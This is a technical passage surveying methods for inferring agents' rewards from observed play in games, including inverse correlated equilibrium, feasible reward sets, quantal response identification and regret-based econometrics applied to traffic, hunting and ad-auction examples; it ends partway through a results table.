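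On the twelve games with human players, the method's log loss was on average 0.0040 above the lowest possible, compared with 0.0093 for the logit formula. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version with one limit for everyone, which has no more freedom than the logit fit, and it averaged 0.0072. Tuning several limits therefore explains more than half of the method's lead, but not all of it.

Six OpenAI language models also played larger games against one another. The entropy-based model fitted better in 111 of 147 pairings and the logit formula in 24, most of them from a single game. The other 12 were too close to call.

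It also did better, on average, when models of the GPT-5 family played against themselves or close relatives. In one game, three of these pairings chose the same outcome 98–99% of the time. That outcome was the game's only Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Raising the rationality parameter in the logit formula can bring its prediction close to such a result, whereas the maximum-entropy prediction remained more spread out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that highly concentrated play is hard to predict when choosing by entropy. MaxEnt ICE could face the same difficulty whenever its constraints allow outcomes that the agents never choose.

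Feik and colleagues studied competing firms using regret but no entropy step. Their simulation tested predictions under market conditions that were not in the training data.

### Another method called ICE

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues tested a 2013 ICE method, rather than MaxEnt ICE, at a simulated intersection. In *An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings*, Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues (2013) assume that the agents play a correlated equilibrium and compute which reward weights are consistent with that. They tried the method on a simulated game of Chicken and on data from a real trial of a mobile fitness game. The fitness game's five players had to balance their privacy against a reward for burning calories, and the researchers wanted to learn how much each player valued the two.

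The method is a linear program. In the notation used for strong rationality, it treats the observed behaviour $\tilde P$ as an equilibrium and looks for weights $w_i$ for each player $i$ that satisfy

$$w_i \cdot v_f(\tilde P) \le 0 \quad \text{for every deviation } f \text{ of player } i.$$

The feature changes $v_f(\tilde P)$ come from the data, so the condition is linear in the weights. Unlike MaxEnt ICE, the linear program has no maximum-entropy step and doesn't produce a joint strategy. Getting a prediction from it therefore requires choosing weights from the set and then one of the equilibria those weights allow.

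The set of weights that fit the data can be very large. For drivers who obey a traffic light in Chicken, the deviations change (safety, ground) by $(0, -\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12, 0)$, so the conditions require only that neither weight is negative. A driver who cares almost entirely about safety fits the data as well as one who cares almost entirely about ground.

For drivers who toss coins, the changes are $(\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$ and $(-\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, which forces the two weights to be equal. This result depends on having the exact frequencies. If a sample contains 27% crashes, 27% double swerves and 23% of each of the other two outcomes, instead of 25% of each, no positive weights satisfy the conditions. The only nonzero solutions have two negative weights, which describe drivers who dislike both safety and gaining ground. A practical version therefore has to tolerate small violations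 of the conditions.

### The 2026 comparison

In January 2026, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared this linear program with two methods of their own. The first, called the corner fit below, is their fit of reward weights and equilibrium corners. The second is a logit best-response model, which uses the same formula as quantal response, except that each driver responds to what the other did last time instead of to the other's average behaviour.

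There were four experiments, one on the game of Chicken and three in a traffic simulator. In the simulator, two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights, and each driver decides whether to wait or go. The features include how soon each car would reach the crossing and how close the two would come to colliding. The table gives the results for the largest sample in each experiment, which is 2,000 observations in the first two and 500 in the others.

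| Experiment | Measure | Linear program | Corner fit | Logit best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, equilibrium play | Average error in the weights | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.131 |
| Traffic, equilibrium play | Average error in the weights | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Traffic with a signal | Decisions predicted correctly | 41.8% | 86.4% | – |
| Traffic without a signal | Decisions predicted correctly | – | – | 72.6% |

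The errors in Chicken are large for all three methods. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one driver and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. Guessing 0.5 for every weight without using the data would give an average error of 0.15, only slightly worse than the linear program's. More data hardly helped the linear program, whose error fell from 0.133 with 500 observations to 0.126 with 2,000. The corner fit's error fell from the same 0.133 to 0.084. The logit model was erratic, with an error of 0.155 at 500 observations and 0.433 at 1,000.

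In the traffic game, each driver had eight weights, one of which was at least 0.9. Guessing equal weights would give an average error of 0.20, and all three methods did better than that. The logit model beat the linear program even though the data came from a correlated equilibrium, which the linear program assumes and the logit model doesn't.

In the third experiment, the signal drew its instructions from a correlated equilibrium and the drivers always obeyed. If the score counts each driver's decision separately, the linear program's 41.8% is worse than tossing a coin. The corner fit had a considerable advantage because the data came from the kind of behaviour it assumes. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues describe no separate test data, so the 86.4% seems to measure how well the model matches the observations used to fit it. None of the four experiments applied what a method had learned to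 a new game.

In the last experiment, nothing ensured that the drivers would reach an equilibrium, so Aguirre Salazar and colleagues report only the logit model's accuracy. It was 72.6% whether they fixed the rationality parameter at 1 for both drivers or estimated it from the data. But the estimates, 1 for one driver and 3 for the other, brought the predicted frequencies of the joint actions closer to the observed ones.

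If both drivers keep responding to each other's last action, their behaviour settles into a single long-run distribution in which their actions at any moment are independent. So the logit model, like quantal response, can't represent drivers who use a traffic light to coordinate.

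## Can the agents' rewards be recovered from their behaviour?

Predicting behaviour is enough for some purposes, such as working out where traffic will go when a city closes a bridge. But a regulator who suspects two firms of fixing prices needs to know what the firms want, not just what they will charge next month. Waugh and colleagues point out that economists often aim only to recover these hidden preferences. Nevo, for example, measured the effects of advertising on breakfast cereal sales and found evidence against price-fixing.

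In the abstract of their 2011 paper, Waugh and colleagues offer a technique for predicting behaviour "as well as recovering a reward function". The abstract of the 2013 version repeats the sentence without those words, and in the text they call behaviour "the only observable quantity". A small example suggests that they were right to remove the claim about recovering rewards.

### One estimate from many weights

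MaxEnt ICE fits a separate vector of weights $\theta_f$ for each deviation $f$. To get one estimate of the agents' reward weights, the 2011 method averages these vectors and gives larger ones more say:

$$\hat w = \sum_f \frac{\lVert\theta_f\rVert_1}{C}\;\theta_f,$$

where $\lVert\theta_f\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $\theta_f$, and $C$ is the limit that the observer sets on the total size of all the vectors. If the sizes add up to less than $C$, the remainder counts as a vector of zeros, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

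When the drivers in Chicken obey a traffic light and $C = 8$, the best weights are $(2, 0)$ for each driver's "swerve instead of staying" and $(0, 2)$ for each driver's "stay instead of swerving". Each of the four vectors has a share of 1/4, so the estimate is $(1, 1)$, which equals the true weights.

This is luck, because the estimate's size depends on the observer's choice of $C$. With $C = 16$ the estimate is $(2, 2)$, and with $C = 4$ it is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The ratio between its two entries isn't reliable either. The prediction depends only on the sum of the two drivers' vectors, so the observer could give Ann $(4, 0)$ and Bob zero for "swerve instead of staying" and leave the other two vectors alone. Every outcome would keep its probability and the total size would still be 8, but the estimate would be $(2, 1)$.

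The estimate also doesn't depend on what these drivers want, as long as they obey the light. Drivers with weights $(5, 1)$ would obey it too. On green, the other driver gives way, so they get 8 for going and 7 for swerving. On red, the other driver goes, so they get 5 for giving way and 0 for crashing. They would therefore produce the same data and the same estimate.

### Two rewards, opposite predictions

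This ambiguity doesn't matter at the old crossing, where both sets of weights explain the same behaviour. Suppose the city then widens the road a little, so that two drivers who both stay scrape past each other instead of crashing. This is unsafe but gains each of them 3 units of ground.

| What happens to the driver | Safety | Ground | Reward with (1, 1) | Reward with (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
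| Both stay and scrape past | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Goes first | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Gives way | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Both swerve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

With weights $(1, 1)$, staying is better whatever the other driver does. It gets 3 instead of 1 against a driver who stays, and 4 instead of 3 against one who swerves. The only equilibrium is for both drivers to ignore the light and scrape past every time. With weights $(5, 1)$, giving way still beats scraping past, so the game is still Chicken and the drivers can go on obeying the light. The two predictions have no outcome in common, and more observations of the old crossing wouldn't help to choose between them.

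MaxEnt ICE never has to choose, but it still has the problem. With the weights it learns from the light when $C = 4$, conditional ICE assigns a probability of 37% to scraping past, 37% to both swerving and 13% to each driver going first. If the drivers keep obeying the light, the log loss is 2.9 bits, which is worse than guessing that all four outcomes are equally likely. The transfer program does no better. Even if the observer rules out negative weights, the program needs a slack of at least 1/2, and with that slack it predicts that the drivers both stay half of the time and both swerve the other half. Rational drivers wouldn't do this under either set of weights, though the observer can at least treat the large slack as a warning.

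### Reporting every reward that fits

One option is to report all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, called the feasible reward set, instead of picking one. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) works out this set for Markov games, where play lasts many steps and the agents' joint action changes the state. The paper assumes that the observer sees a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

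Agent $i$'s reward then has to satisfy a condition only at combinations of actions $a$ where all the other agents do what they did in the data:

$$R_i(s, a) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_i(s') - A_i(s, a).$$

Here $V_i(s)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$. The last term, $A_i$, is what the agent loses by departing from its observed action. It is zero if the agent doesn't depart and can't be negative if it does. The observer may pick any $V_i$ and any such $A_i$, and each choice gives a reward that fits. Rewards at all other combinations are completely free, because no single agent can bring those about. (The formula as Freihaut and Ramponi print it would fix those rewards too, but their own example correctly leaves them free.)

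That example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. The observer sees both hunt stag. The table gives the rewards of hunter 1 and hunter 2 in the true game and in two other games that fit the observation.

| | True game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only hunter 1 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
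| Only hunter 2 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | both stag; both hare | both stag | both stag; either one alone |

In the first alternative, hunting stag is always best, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears. In the second, two new equilibria appear in which the hunters choose different prey. Freihaut and Ramponi argue that this kind of ambiguity is less damaging for a single agent, because all optimal behaviours under a given reward have the same value. In a game, different equilibria can have very different values.

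They consider keeping only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game. This would exclude both alternatives, but the observer would need to know equilibria that nobody has played, and computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

Recovering the rewards also requires a lot of data. Freihaut and Ramponi assume a simulator in which the observer can try any joint action in any state, and their bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of joint actions. If each driver has four routes, adding a driver quadruples the bound. Their experiments cover only simple games.

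### How much data the set needs

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, ask how many observations are needed to estimate the set accurately in the simplest case. In this case, two players have $n$ actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, and they randomise independently. The observer sees only their actions. An estimate is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if every game in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set whose payoffs all lie within $\varepsilon$ of its own, and every game in the estimated set has such a counterpart in the true set.

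If the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, no amount of data is enough to determine which rewards fit their behaviour. Suppose Bob always swerves and Ann always stays. Ann's behaviour then fits any rewards that make staying at least as good for her as swerving. But if she swerves one time in a million, an exact equilibrium requires staying and swerving to give her exactly the same expected reward. A sample that misses her rare swerves looks the same in both cases, even though the two sets of possible rewards are very different.

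Barbara and colleagues offer two ways out. One is to assume that players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$. The number of observations then has to be about

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions the players use at all. An action with a probability of 1%, for instance, takes about 300 observations to show up with 95% confidence. The second is the cost of measuring the frequencies.

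The other way out is to assume only that neither player can gain more than some tolerance $\alpha$ by deviating. If Ann swerves with probability $\pi$ and each swerve costs her $g$, her average loss is $\pi g$, so the data fit any $g$ up to $\alpha/\pi$. A one-in-a-million swerve no longer forces her to be indifferent. But to locate the limit $\alpha/\pi$ within a small percentage, the observer has to measure $\pi$ within a similar percentage, which takes many observations when $\pi$ is as small as $\alpha$. The cost works out at about

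$$\frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 \alpha}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is small, so halving the tolerance doubles the data. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can beat either rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors, and that a very simple one achieves both: count how often each player used each action, and return every game in which those frequencies are an equilibrium. Linear inequalities describe the result, so a computer can handle it easily.

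More data makes the set accurate but doesn't make it small. The set always contains the game in which every payoff is zero, and in the traffic light example even a perfectly accurate set would contain both $(1, 1)$ and $(5, 1)$. Barbara and colleagues intend the observer to narrow the set afterwards, for example by using the knowledge that the game is symmetric. Their results don't yet cover the traffic light example, because they leave correlated equilibria to future work.

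### Learning from mistakes

If a player always chooses the best action, its behaviour shows only which action is best. Quantal response assumes that players make mistakes more often when those mistakes lose them less reward, so the frequency of mistakes also shows how much better the best action is. Freihaut and Ramponi use this to exclude the false stag hunts.

Suppose the two hunters share the same payoffs but have rationality parameters of 0.5 and 1. In equilibrium, hunter 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and hunter 2 does so 89% of the time. Let $u$ be what a hunter loses by switching to hare when the other hunts stag, and $v$ what a hunter loses by switching to stag when the other hunts hare. The logit formula gives one equation per hunter:

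$$0.89\,u - 0.11\,v = \frac{1}{0.5}\log\frac{0.78}{0.22}, \qquad 0.78\,u - 0.22\,v = \log\frac{0.89}{0.11}.$$

The solution is $u \approx 3$ and $v \approx 1$, as in the true game, and neither alternative fits. The four payoffs remain unknown, since adding the same amount to all of them does not change the hunters' behaviour. The example also requires the hunters to differ in rationality, because the two equations would be the same if the hunters were equally rational and behaved alike.

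Freihaut and Ramponi show that an observer of quantal response play can generally recover only an action's average reward against what the other player actually does, not the reward at each combination of actions. The observer can recover the full reward up to a constant if the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each player's action. But under this second assumption, the immediate advantage of one action over another never depends on what the opponent does, whereas in Chicken, whether it is better to swerve depends on whether the opponent swerves.

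They also value quantal response because it supposedly leaves a single equilibrium. That is true in zero-sum games, but Chicken can have three.

### When the equations have one solution

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the zero-sum assumption and replaces separate terms with reward features. Suppose a smuggler and a patrol each choose the highway or the back road. The smuggler's reward has two features, getting through (1 if the two choose different roads) and saving time (1 if the smuggler takes the highway), with unknown weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The patrol wants that reward to be small. Both have a known rationality parameter of 1.

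The observer sees the smuggler on the highway with frequency $p$ and the patrol there with frequency $q$. Taking the highway instead of the back road changes the smuggler's chance of getting through by $1 - 2q$ and always saves time. For the patrol, moving to the highway lowers the smuggler's chance by $2p - 1$ and has no effect on time. Taking logarithms of the logit formula gives

$$(1 - 2q)\,w_1 + w_2 = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad (2p - 1)\,w_1 = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

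These equations are linear in the weights, although the equilibrium is a nonlinear function of them. If $p$ is 62.5% and $q$ is 62.2%, the second equation gives $w_1 \approx 2$ and the first then gives $w_2 \approx 1$.

With $m$ actions for one player and $n$ for the other, there are $m + n - 2$ equations of this kind, each comparing an action with a reference action. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights have a unique solution exactly when the rank of the system, the number of independent equations, equals the number of weights. For two players with six actions each, the equations can therefore determine at most ten weights. The full payoff table has 36 entries, so it could not be recovered uniquely without features.

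The condition can fail even when there are enough equations. If the smuggler doesn't care about time, both players choose each option half the time whatever the value of $w_1$, and the second equation becomes $0 = 0$. Even if the smuggler does care about time, a small sampling error can noticeably change the estimate of $w_1$. If a sample puts the smuggler on the highway 60% of the time instead of 62.5%, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.5.

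In practice, Liao and colleagues estimate the frequencies by counting, then find the weights that come closest to solving all the equations. When the solution isn't unique, they report every set of weights below a certain size that approximately solves them. They tested both cases on simulated players, with samples of a thousand to a million observations.

- With two features and four and six actions, the solution was unique. The error in the weights shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size, as the theory predicts.
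- With six features and six actions each, it was not unique. The estimated weights didn't converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium computed from them did converge to the true equilibrium.

The second result shows the risk of judging a reward by how well it reproduces behaviour. The same problem appeared, to a lesser degree, in a simulated game with six steps and four states. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 observations cut the error in behaviour by 66%, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, but the error in the rewards by only 41%, from 2.46 to 1.44. To find the reward at one step of such a game, the observer has to subtract the value of everything that follows, so the rank condition must hold at that step and at every later one.

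Liao and colleagues regard a wrong reward as a valid explanation of the behaviour if it reproduces the equilibrium. It is valid for the game in the data, but the scrape-past example shows that rewards which explain the same behaviour in one game can predict different behaviour when the game changes. None of Liao and colleagues' experiments changed the game.

Like other quantal response models, this one assumes that agents choose independently. Applying the same equations to drivers who obey a traffic light would model each driver as tossing a separate coin and yield equal weights for safety and ground, even if the true weights were $(5, 1)$.

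### Caring more or choosing more carefully

Liao and colleagues have to know the rationality parameter. An observer who doesn't know it can't tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, deal with this case. They write the equations as

$$X w = \tau y,$$

where $X$ contains the average feature differences, $y$ contains the logarithms, and $\tau$ is the temperature, the inverse of the rationality parameter. If $(w, \tau)$ is a solution, so is $(kw, k\tau)$ for every positive $k$.

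To pick one solution, Virk and colleagues assume that the observer knows the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The method first solves for $w/\tau$ by least squares, then rescales the result to the assumed length. The scaling factor is the temperature. For the smuggler and the patrol, $w/\tau$ is $(2, 1)$, whose length is 2.24. If the assumed length is 1, the weights are $(0.89, 0.45)$ and the temperature is 0.45. They prove that the answer is unique if the rank condition holds and the players don't choose completely at random.

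They tested the method on random games with ten actions per player, five features, a weight vector of length 1 and a temperature of 2. They compared it with the method of Liao and colleagues using 10,000 observations, under correct and incorrect assumptions about the temperature.

| What the observer assumes | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Length is 1 (correct) | 0.12 |
| Temperature is 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
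| Temperature is 1 | 0.50 |
| Temperature is 4 | 1.04 |

Virk and colleagues conclude that their method does nearly as well as one given the temperature, without needing it, but their method was given the true length of the weight vector, which is just as informative. All four rows use the same least-squares solution and differ only in how they scale it. Assuming half the true temperature halves the length of the weight vector, an error of 0.5, and assuming twice the true temperature doubles it, an error of 1. Almost all of the error in the last two rows therefore comes from scaling.

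In another test, they gave the method a wrong length for $w$, from a tenth of the true one to ten times as much. The ratios between the weights stayed accurate, and the temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length. The observer doesn't need to separate $w$ from $\tau$ to predict behaviour in a new game, as long as the players are equally careful there, because quantal response behaviour depends only on $w/\tau$. The scale does matter for questions such as how large a toll would change a driver's mind, and a feature measured in money helps more there than an assumed length. The observer can set that feature's weight to 1 and read the other weights as prices.

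The method depends on the assumption that both players have the same rationality parameter. If the patrol's is 2 and the smuggler's is 1, the same frequencies give $w_1 \approx 1$ and $w_2 \approx 0.75$, so getting through matters only 1.3 times as much as saving time, instead of twice as much. Players may well differ this much, as the two drivers at Aguirre Salazar and colleagues' simulated crossing did.

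### Searching for the weights that leave nothing to gain

A different approach makes no assumption about how players err. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, look for weights under which the observed joint strategy $x$ leaves the players as little as possible to gain:

$$\min_w \max_y \sum_i \big( u_i(y_i, x_{-i}; w) - u_i(x; w) \big).$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s average reward, $y_i$ is a strategy the player could switch to, and $x_{-i}$ is what the others do. They describe this as a contest between a destabiliser, who looks for the most profitable deviations, and a stabiliser, who adjusts the weights to make those deviations unprofitable. If the total gain reaches zero, the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium under the weights found. Feik and colleagues also minimise total gains, but they sum the gains in hindsight for each observed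 outcome, whereas this method uses average rewards.

The advantage is speed, because a simple gradient method reaches the minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This holds when the players' possible gains are convex in the weights, as they are if reward is a weighted sum of features. The method needs an oracle, a function that returns the players' rewards for any strategies and weights. For Markov games, a simulator can serve as the oracle, even if its outputs are noisy.

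Finding a minimum quickly still doesn't identify which minimum is the true one. Goktas and colleagues note that the method extends to correlated equilibria, so it can be applied to the traffic light example. If the search starts from weights of $(-1, 2)$, which describe drivers who enjoy danger, each driver could gain 1/2 on average by staying on red. The stabiliser therefore raises the weight on safety until the gain disappears at $(0, 2)$, and the search stops there. These weights describe drivers who don't care about safety. If the search started at $(1, 1)$ or $(5, 1)$, it would stop at once, because neither leaves the drivers anything to gain.

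Goktas and colleagues also address a harder problem, in which the observer sees only samples of play or a summary such as market prices. They search jointly for weights and an equilibrium that reproduces the observations on average. With summaries, they guarantee only that the search reaches a point that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best point overall.

In simulated markets, the approach was effective at recovering what buyers were willing to pay. On real data from the Spanish electricity market, it predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts a series from its own past values. Only the simulated test checks the recovered rewards, since nobody knows the true rewards of the Spanish power companies and traders. The electricity result shows that a game model can forecast well, but the experiments of Liao and colleagues show that this is possible even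 with the wrong rewards.

### Watching more than one game

If the traffic-light data can't distinguish $(1, 1)$ from $(5, 1)$, data from a different crossing may. If drivers obey the light at a crossing where they could scrape past, they must value safety at least three times as much as ground, since otherwise a driver on red would do better to stay. If they still obey when scraping past gains 4 units of ground, but both stay when it gains 6, they value safety between 4 and 6 times as much as ground. Each new crossing adds a linear inequality, and a well-chosen crossing can rule out more rewards than any number of further observations at the old one.

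This assumes that the drivers have the same weights at every crossing and don't make mistakes. If they do make mistakes, the observer can't tell whether a driver who stays on red values ground highly or has made a mistake. The observer can at best work out which rewards are consistent with each amount of regret, as researchers have done for bidders in auctions.

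## What can be inferred from agents who are still learning?

Advertisers on a search engine may change their bids several times an hour, because rivals come and go and the search engine keeps experimenting with its auctions. An observer who wants to infer what a click is worth to each advertiser therefore can't reasonably assume that the advertisers have reached an equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that each advertiser learns well enough to have little regret.

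This section uses a narrower kind of regret than the swap regret in earlier sections, which allows any rule for replacing some actions with others. The narrower kind compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by taking one fixed action in every round, with the other agents' actions unchanged. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls this best-in-hindsight regret, though "fixed-action regret" is a plainer name.

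### Learning rules that keep regret low

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on, whatever the other players do. Simple rules achieve this. In exponential weights, the player gives each action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, the player multiplies every weight by a factor that is larger the better the action did in that round. With $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and $h$, a suitable choice of factor keeps the expected regret per round below

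$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}.$$

With ten possible bids, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 1,500 rounds, this is about 0.08. The player doesn't need to know the rules of the game or what the other players want. This version needs to see what every action would have earned, but slower versions need only the payoff of the action taken.

The randomness is essential. Suppose a player with two actions always picks the one with the better record. An opponent who can predict this choice can make it earn 0 and the other action earn 1 in every round. The player then earns nothing, although always playing one of the two actions would have earned 1 in at least half of the rounds.

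Low regret is a weaker assumption than equilibrium. Hartline proves that players have no swap regret exactly when the record of their play, taken as a joint strategy, is a correlated equilibrium. If they have no fixed-action regret, the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to the same action every time. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. Play doesn't have to converge. In one of Hartline's examples, two players cycle through the same six outcomes forever, and the record of their play is still a correlated equilibrium.

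His example, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6, also shows how much weaker the coarse condition is. Suppose Ann plays scissors against Bob's paper half the time, and paper against his scissors the other half. Each of them earns 0 on average. Always playing rock would also earn 0, and the other two fixed actions would earn much less because of the ties, so neither player has any fixed-action regret. But either player could turn every loss into a win by playing rock instead of paper. With only two actions, as in Chicken, a player with no regret of one kind has none of the other.

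### Which values fit the bids?

An advertiser who values a click at $v$ earns $v$ times the number of clicks, minus the payments. This is a weighted sum of two features, as in the earlier sections, but the weight on payments is known to be −1. This rules out explaining the behaviour with all-zero weights or doubling all the weights. The unknowns are $v$ and the advertiser's regret.

Let $\Delta P(b)$ be the change in average clicks if the advertiser had always bid $b$, and $\Delta C(b)$ the change in average payments. The regret is at most $\varepsilon$ when

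$$v\,\Delta P(b) \le \Delta C(b) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every fixed bid } b.$$

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of pairs $(v, \varepsilon)$ that satisfy all these inequalities the rationalizable set. Each inequality is linear in $v$ and $\varepsilon$, so the set is convex, and the possible values $v$ for any given regret $\varepsilon$ form an interval. In games where the payoff isn't linear in the unknown, the set can have any shape.

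Suppose a single advertising slot is auctioned four times. The slot always brings one click, and the highest bidder wins and pays the highest rival bid.

| Auction | Highest rival bid | Advertiser's bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Loses |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | Wins, pays 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | Wins, pays 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | Wins, pays 6 |

The advertiser averaged 0.75 clicks and a payment of 3.5. Always bidding 4 would have won only the two cheap auctions, for an average of 0.5 clicks and a payment of 1. The inequality for that bid is $-\tfrac14 v \le -2.5 + \varepsilon$, or $v \ge 10 - 4\varepsilon$. Always bidding 7 would have won everything, for 1 click and a payment of 4, which gives $v \le 2 + 4\varepsilon$. (Never winning gives a third inequality, which doesn't matter unless $\varepsilon$ is above 2.)

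The advertiser paid for expensive clicks and missed a cheap one. No value of a click makes that the best choice, since zero regret would require the value to be at least 10 and at most 2. The smallest regret that fits is $\varepsilon = 1$, and then the value must be 6. If the regret could be as high as 1.5, any value from 4 to 8 would fit, and if it could be as high as 2, any value from 2 to 10.

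The observer doesn't know the true regret, so picking one value takes a further assumption. Hartline picks the pair with the least regret, which here gives a value of 6. Nekipelov and colleagues instead minimise relative regret, the share of the best available payoff that the advertiser missed. This makes it easier to compare advertisements, but it can favour high values, since a larger value also makes the best payoff larger. In the example, the relative regret is 50% at a value of 6 and 33% at 10, and it keeps falling towards 25% as the value rises, so minimising it would give the highest value allowed.

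Hartline points out that an observer who knows all the bids and the auction rules can compute the set without statistical estimation, because the inequalities then use what each bid would actually have earned. A search engine runs too many auctions to recompute them all, so Nekipelov and colleagues work with a sample. Under mild smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. An earlier method that assumes equilibrium has nearly the same rate, so the weaker assumption requires little extra data.

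If the observer assumes low swap regret, the rationalizable set stays the same or shrinks, because the advertiser must then satisfy more conditions.

### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. All nine were in the same industry and changed their bids often, which suggests that software was setting the bids. On average, the advertisers bid about 60% of the estimated value of a click.

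In each account, almost 30% of the listings (an advertisement paired with a search term) had a relative regret of practically zero. For the rest, relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that about half of the listings had reached a stable state and that many others were still learning. But 30% seems a better estimate of how many had settled, and high regret may have causes other than learning, such as an advertiser being bad at bidding or the value of a click changing during the week.

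Nobody outside these companies knows what a click was worth to them, so the Bing data can't show whether the estimates are right.

### People whose values were known

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, solved this problem with an experiment in which they had assigned the values themselves. In each of 24 sessions, five people competed for five advertising slots in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. Half the sessions used the VCG payment rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best. The other half used the generalised second-price rule, common in practice, under which each advertiser pays just enough to keep their slot. Half the players were told their value, and the others had to work it out from their earnings.

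The players never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even under VCG with known values, where they had no reason to. But their regret fell. In the second half of the session, players in each version of the experiment missed 10–20% of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

Players varied widely around this average. Those with the highest value missed less than 6%, while those with the lowest missed more than 50%. Rational players with low values should accept the worst slots, but Nisan and Noti suggest that the low-value players found this frustrating and kept trying to win. Since the values were assigned at random, the difference can't come from the players' education or ability. The absolute losses were less dramatic, because low-value players had little to earn.

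Nisan and Noti then hid the values and estimated each one as the value that gave the player the least regret. Under VCG, the typical error (root mean square) was 23.4% of the true value, the same as when using the player's average bid as the estimate. Under the second-price rule, it was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant. So dropping the equilibrium assumption didn't make the estimates worse, but it didn't improve them much.

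The errors were largest where the players had the most regret. Under VCG, the errors were about 40% for the lowest-value players and 13% for the highest. The method mostly overestimated low values because it treated overbidding as evidence that a player valued clicks more. Under the second-price rule, the average estimate for the lowest-value players was 137% of their true value.

### Using the whole regret curve

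The value with the least regret may be only slightly better than many others. In Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, the estimate is therefore an average over all the possible values, in which values with less regret count for more:

$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_v v\, e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(v)}}{\sum_v e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(v)}}$$

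A large λ gives the value with the least regret, and λ = 0 gives the middle of the range. The weights have the same exponential form as the maximum-entropy formula for routes, and they have the most entropy of any distribution over the possible values with the same average regret.

Their worked example comes from a laboratory game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other Left or Right. The first player earns an unknown $x$ from Up and Left, 0 from Up and Right, 9 from Down and Left, and 10 from Down and Right. In one session, these four outcomes occurred 7%, 4%, 61% and 28% of the time.

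The first player averaged $0.07x + 8.29$. Always playing Down would have earned 9.32, and always playing Up would have earned $0.68x$. The regret is smallest where these two payoffs are equal, at $x \approx 13.7$, which is also the estimate from Nash equilibrium. Among whole numbers, 13 has the least regret. Each unit below 13.7 adds 0.07 to the regret, while each unit above it adds 0.61, so small mistakes by the player are much more consistent with a true $x$ well below 13.7 than with one well above it. With λ = 3, the weighted average is 10.2, compared with a true value of 10.

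Nisan and Noti tested the method on 108 sessions of 12 such games, from an experiment that Selten and Chmura published in 2008. Each session had eight players and 200 rounds. Nisan and Noti hid one of the eight payoffs at a time and estimated it from the rest. They also returned to their own auction data, this time using all 1,500 auctions. The table gives the typical errors, in payoff units for the games and in coins for the auctions.

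| Data | Equilibrium | Least regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with two actions each | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
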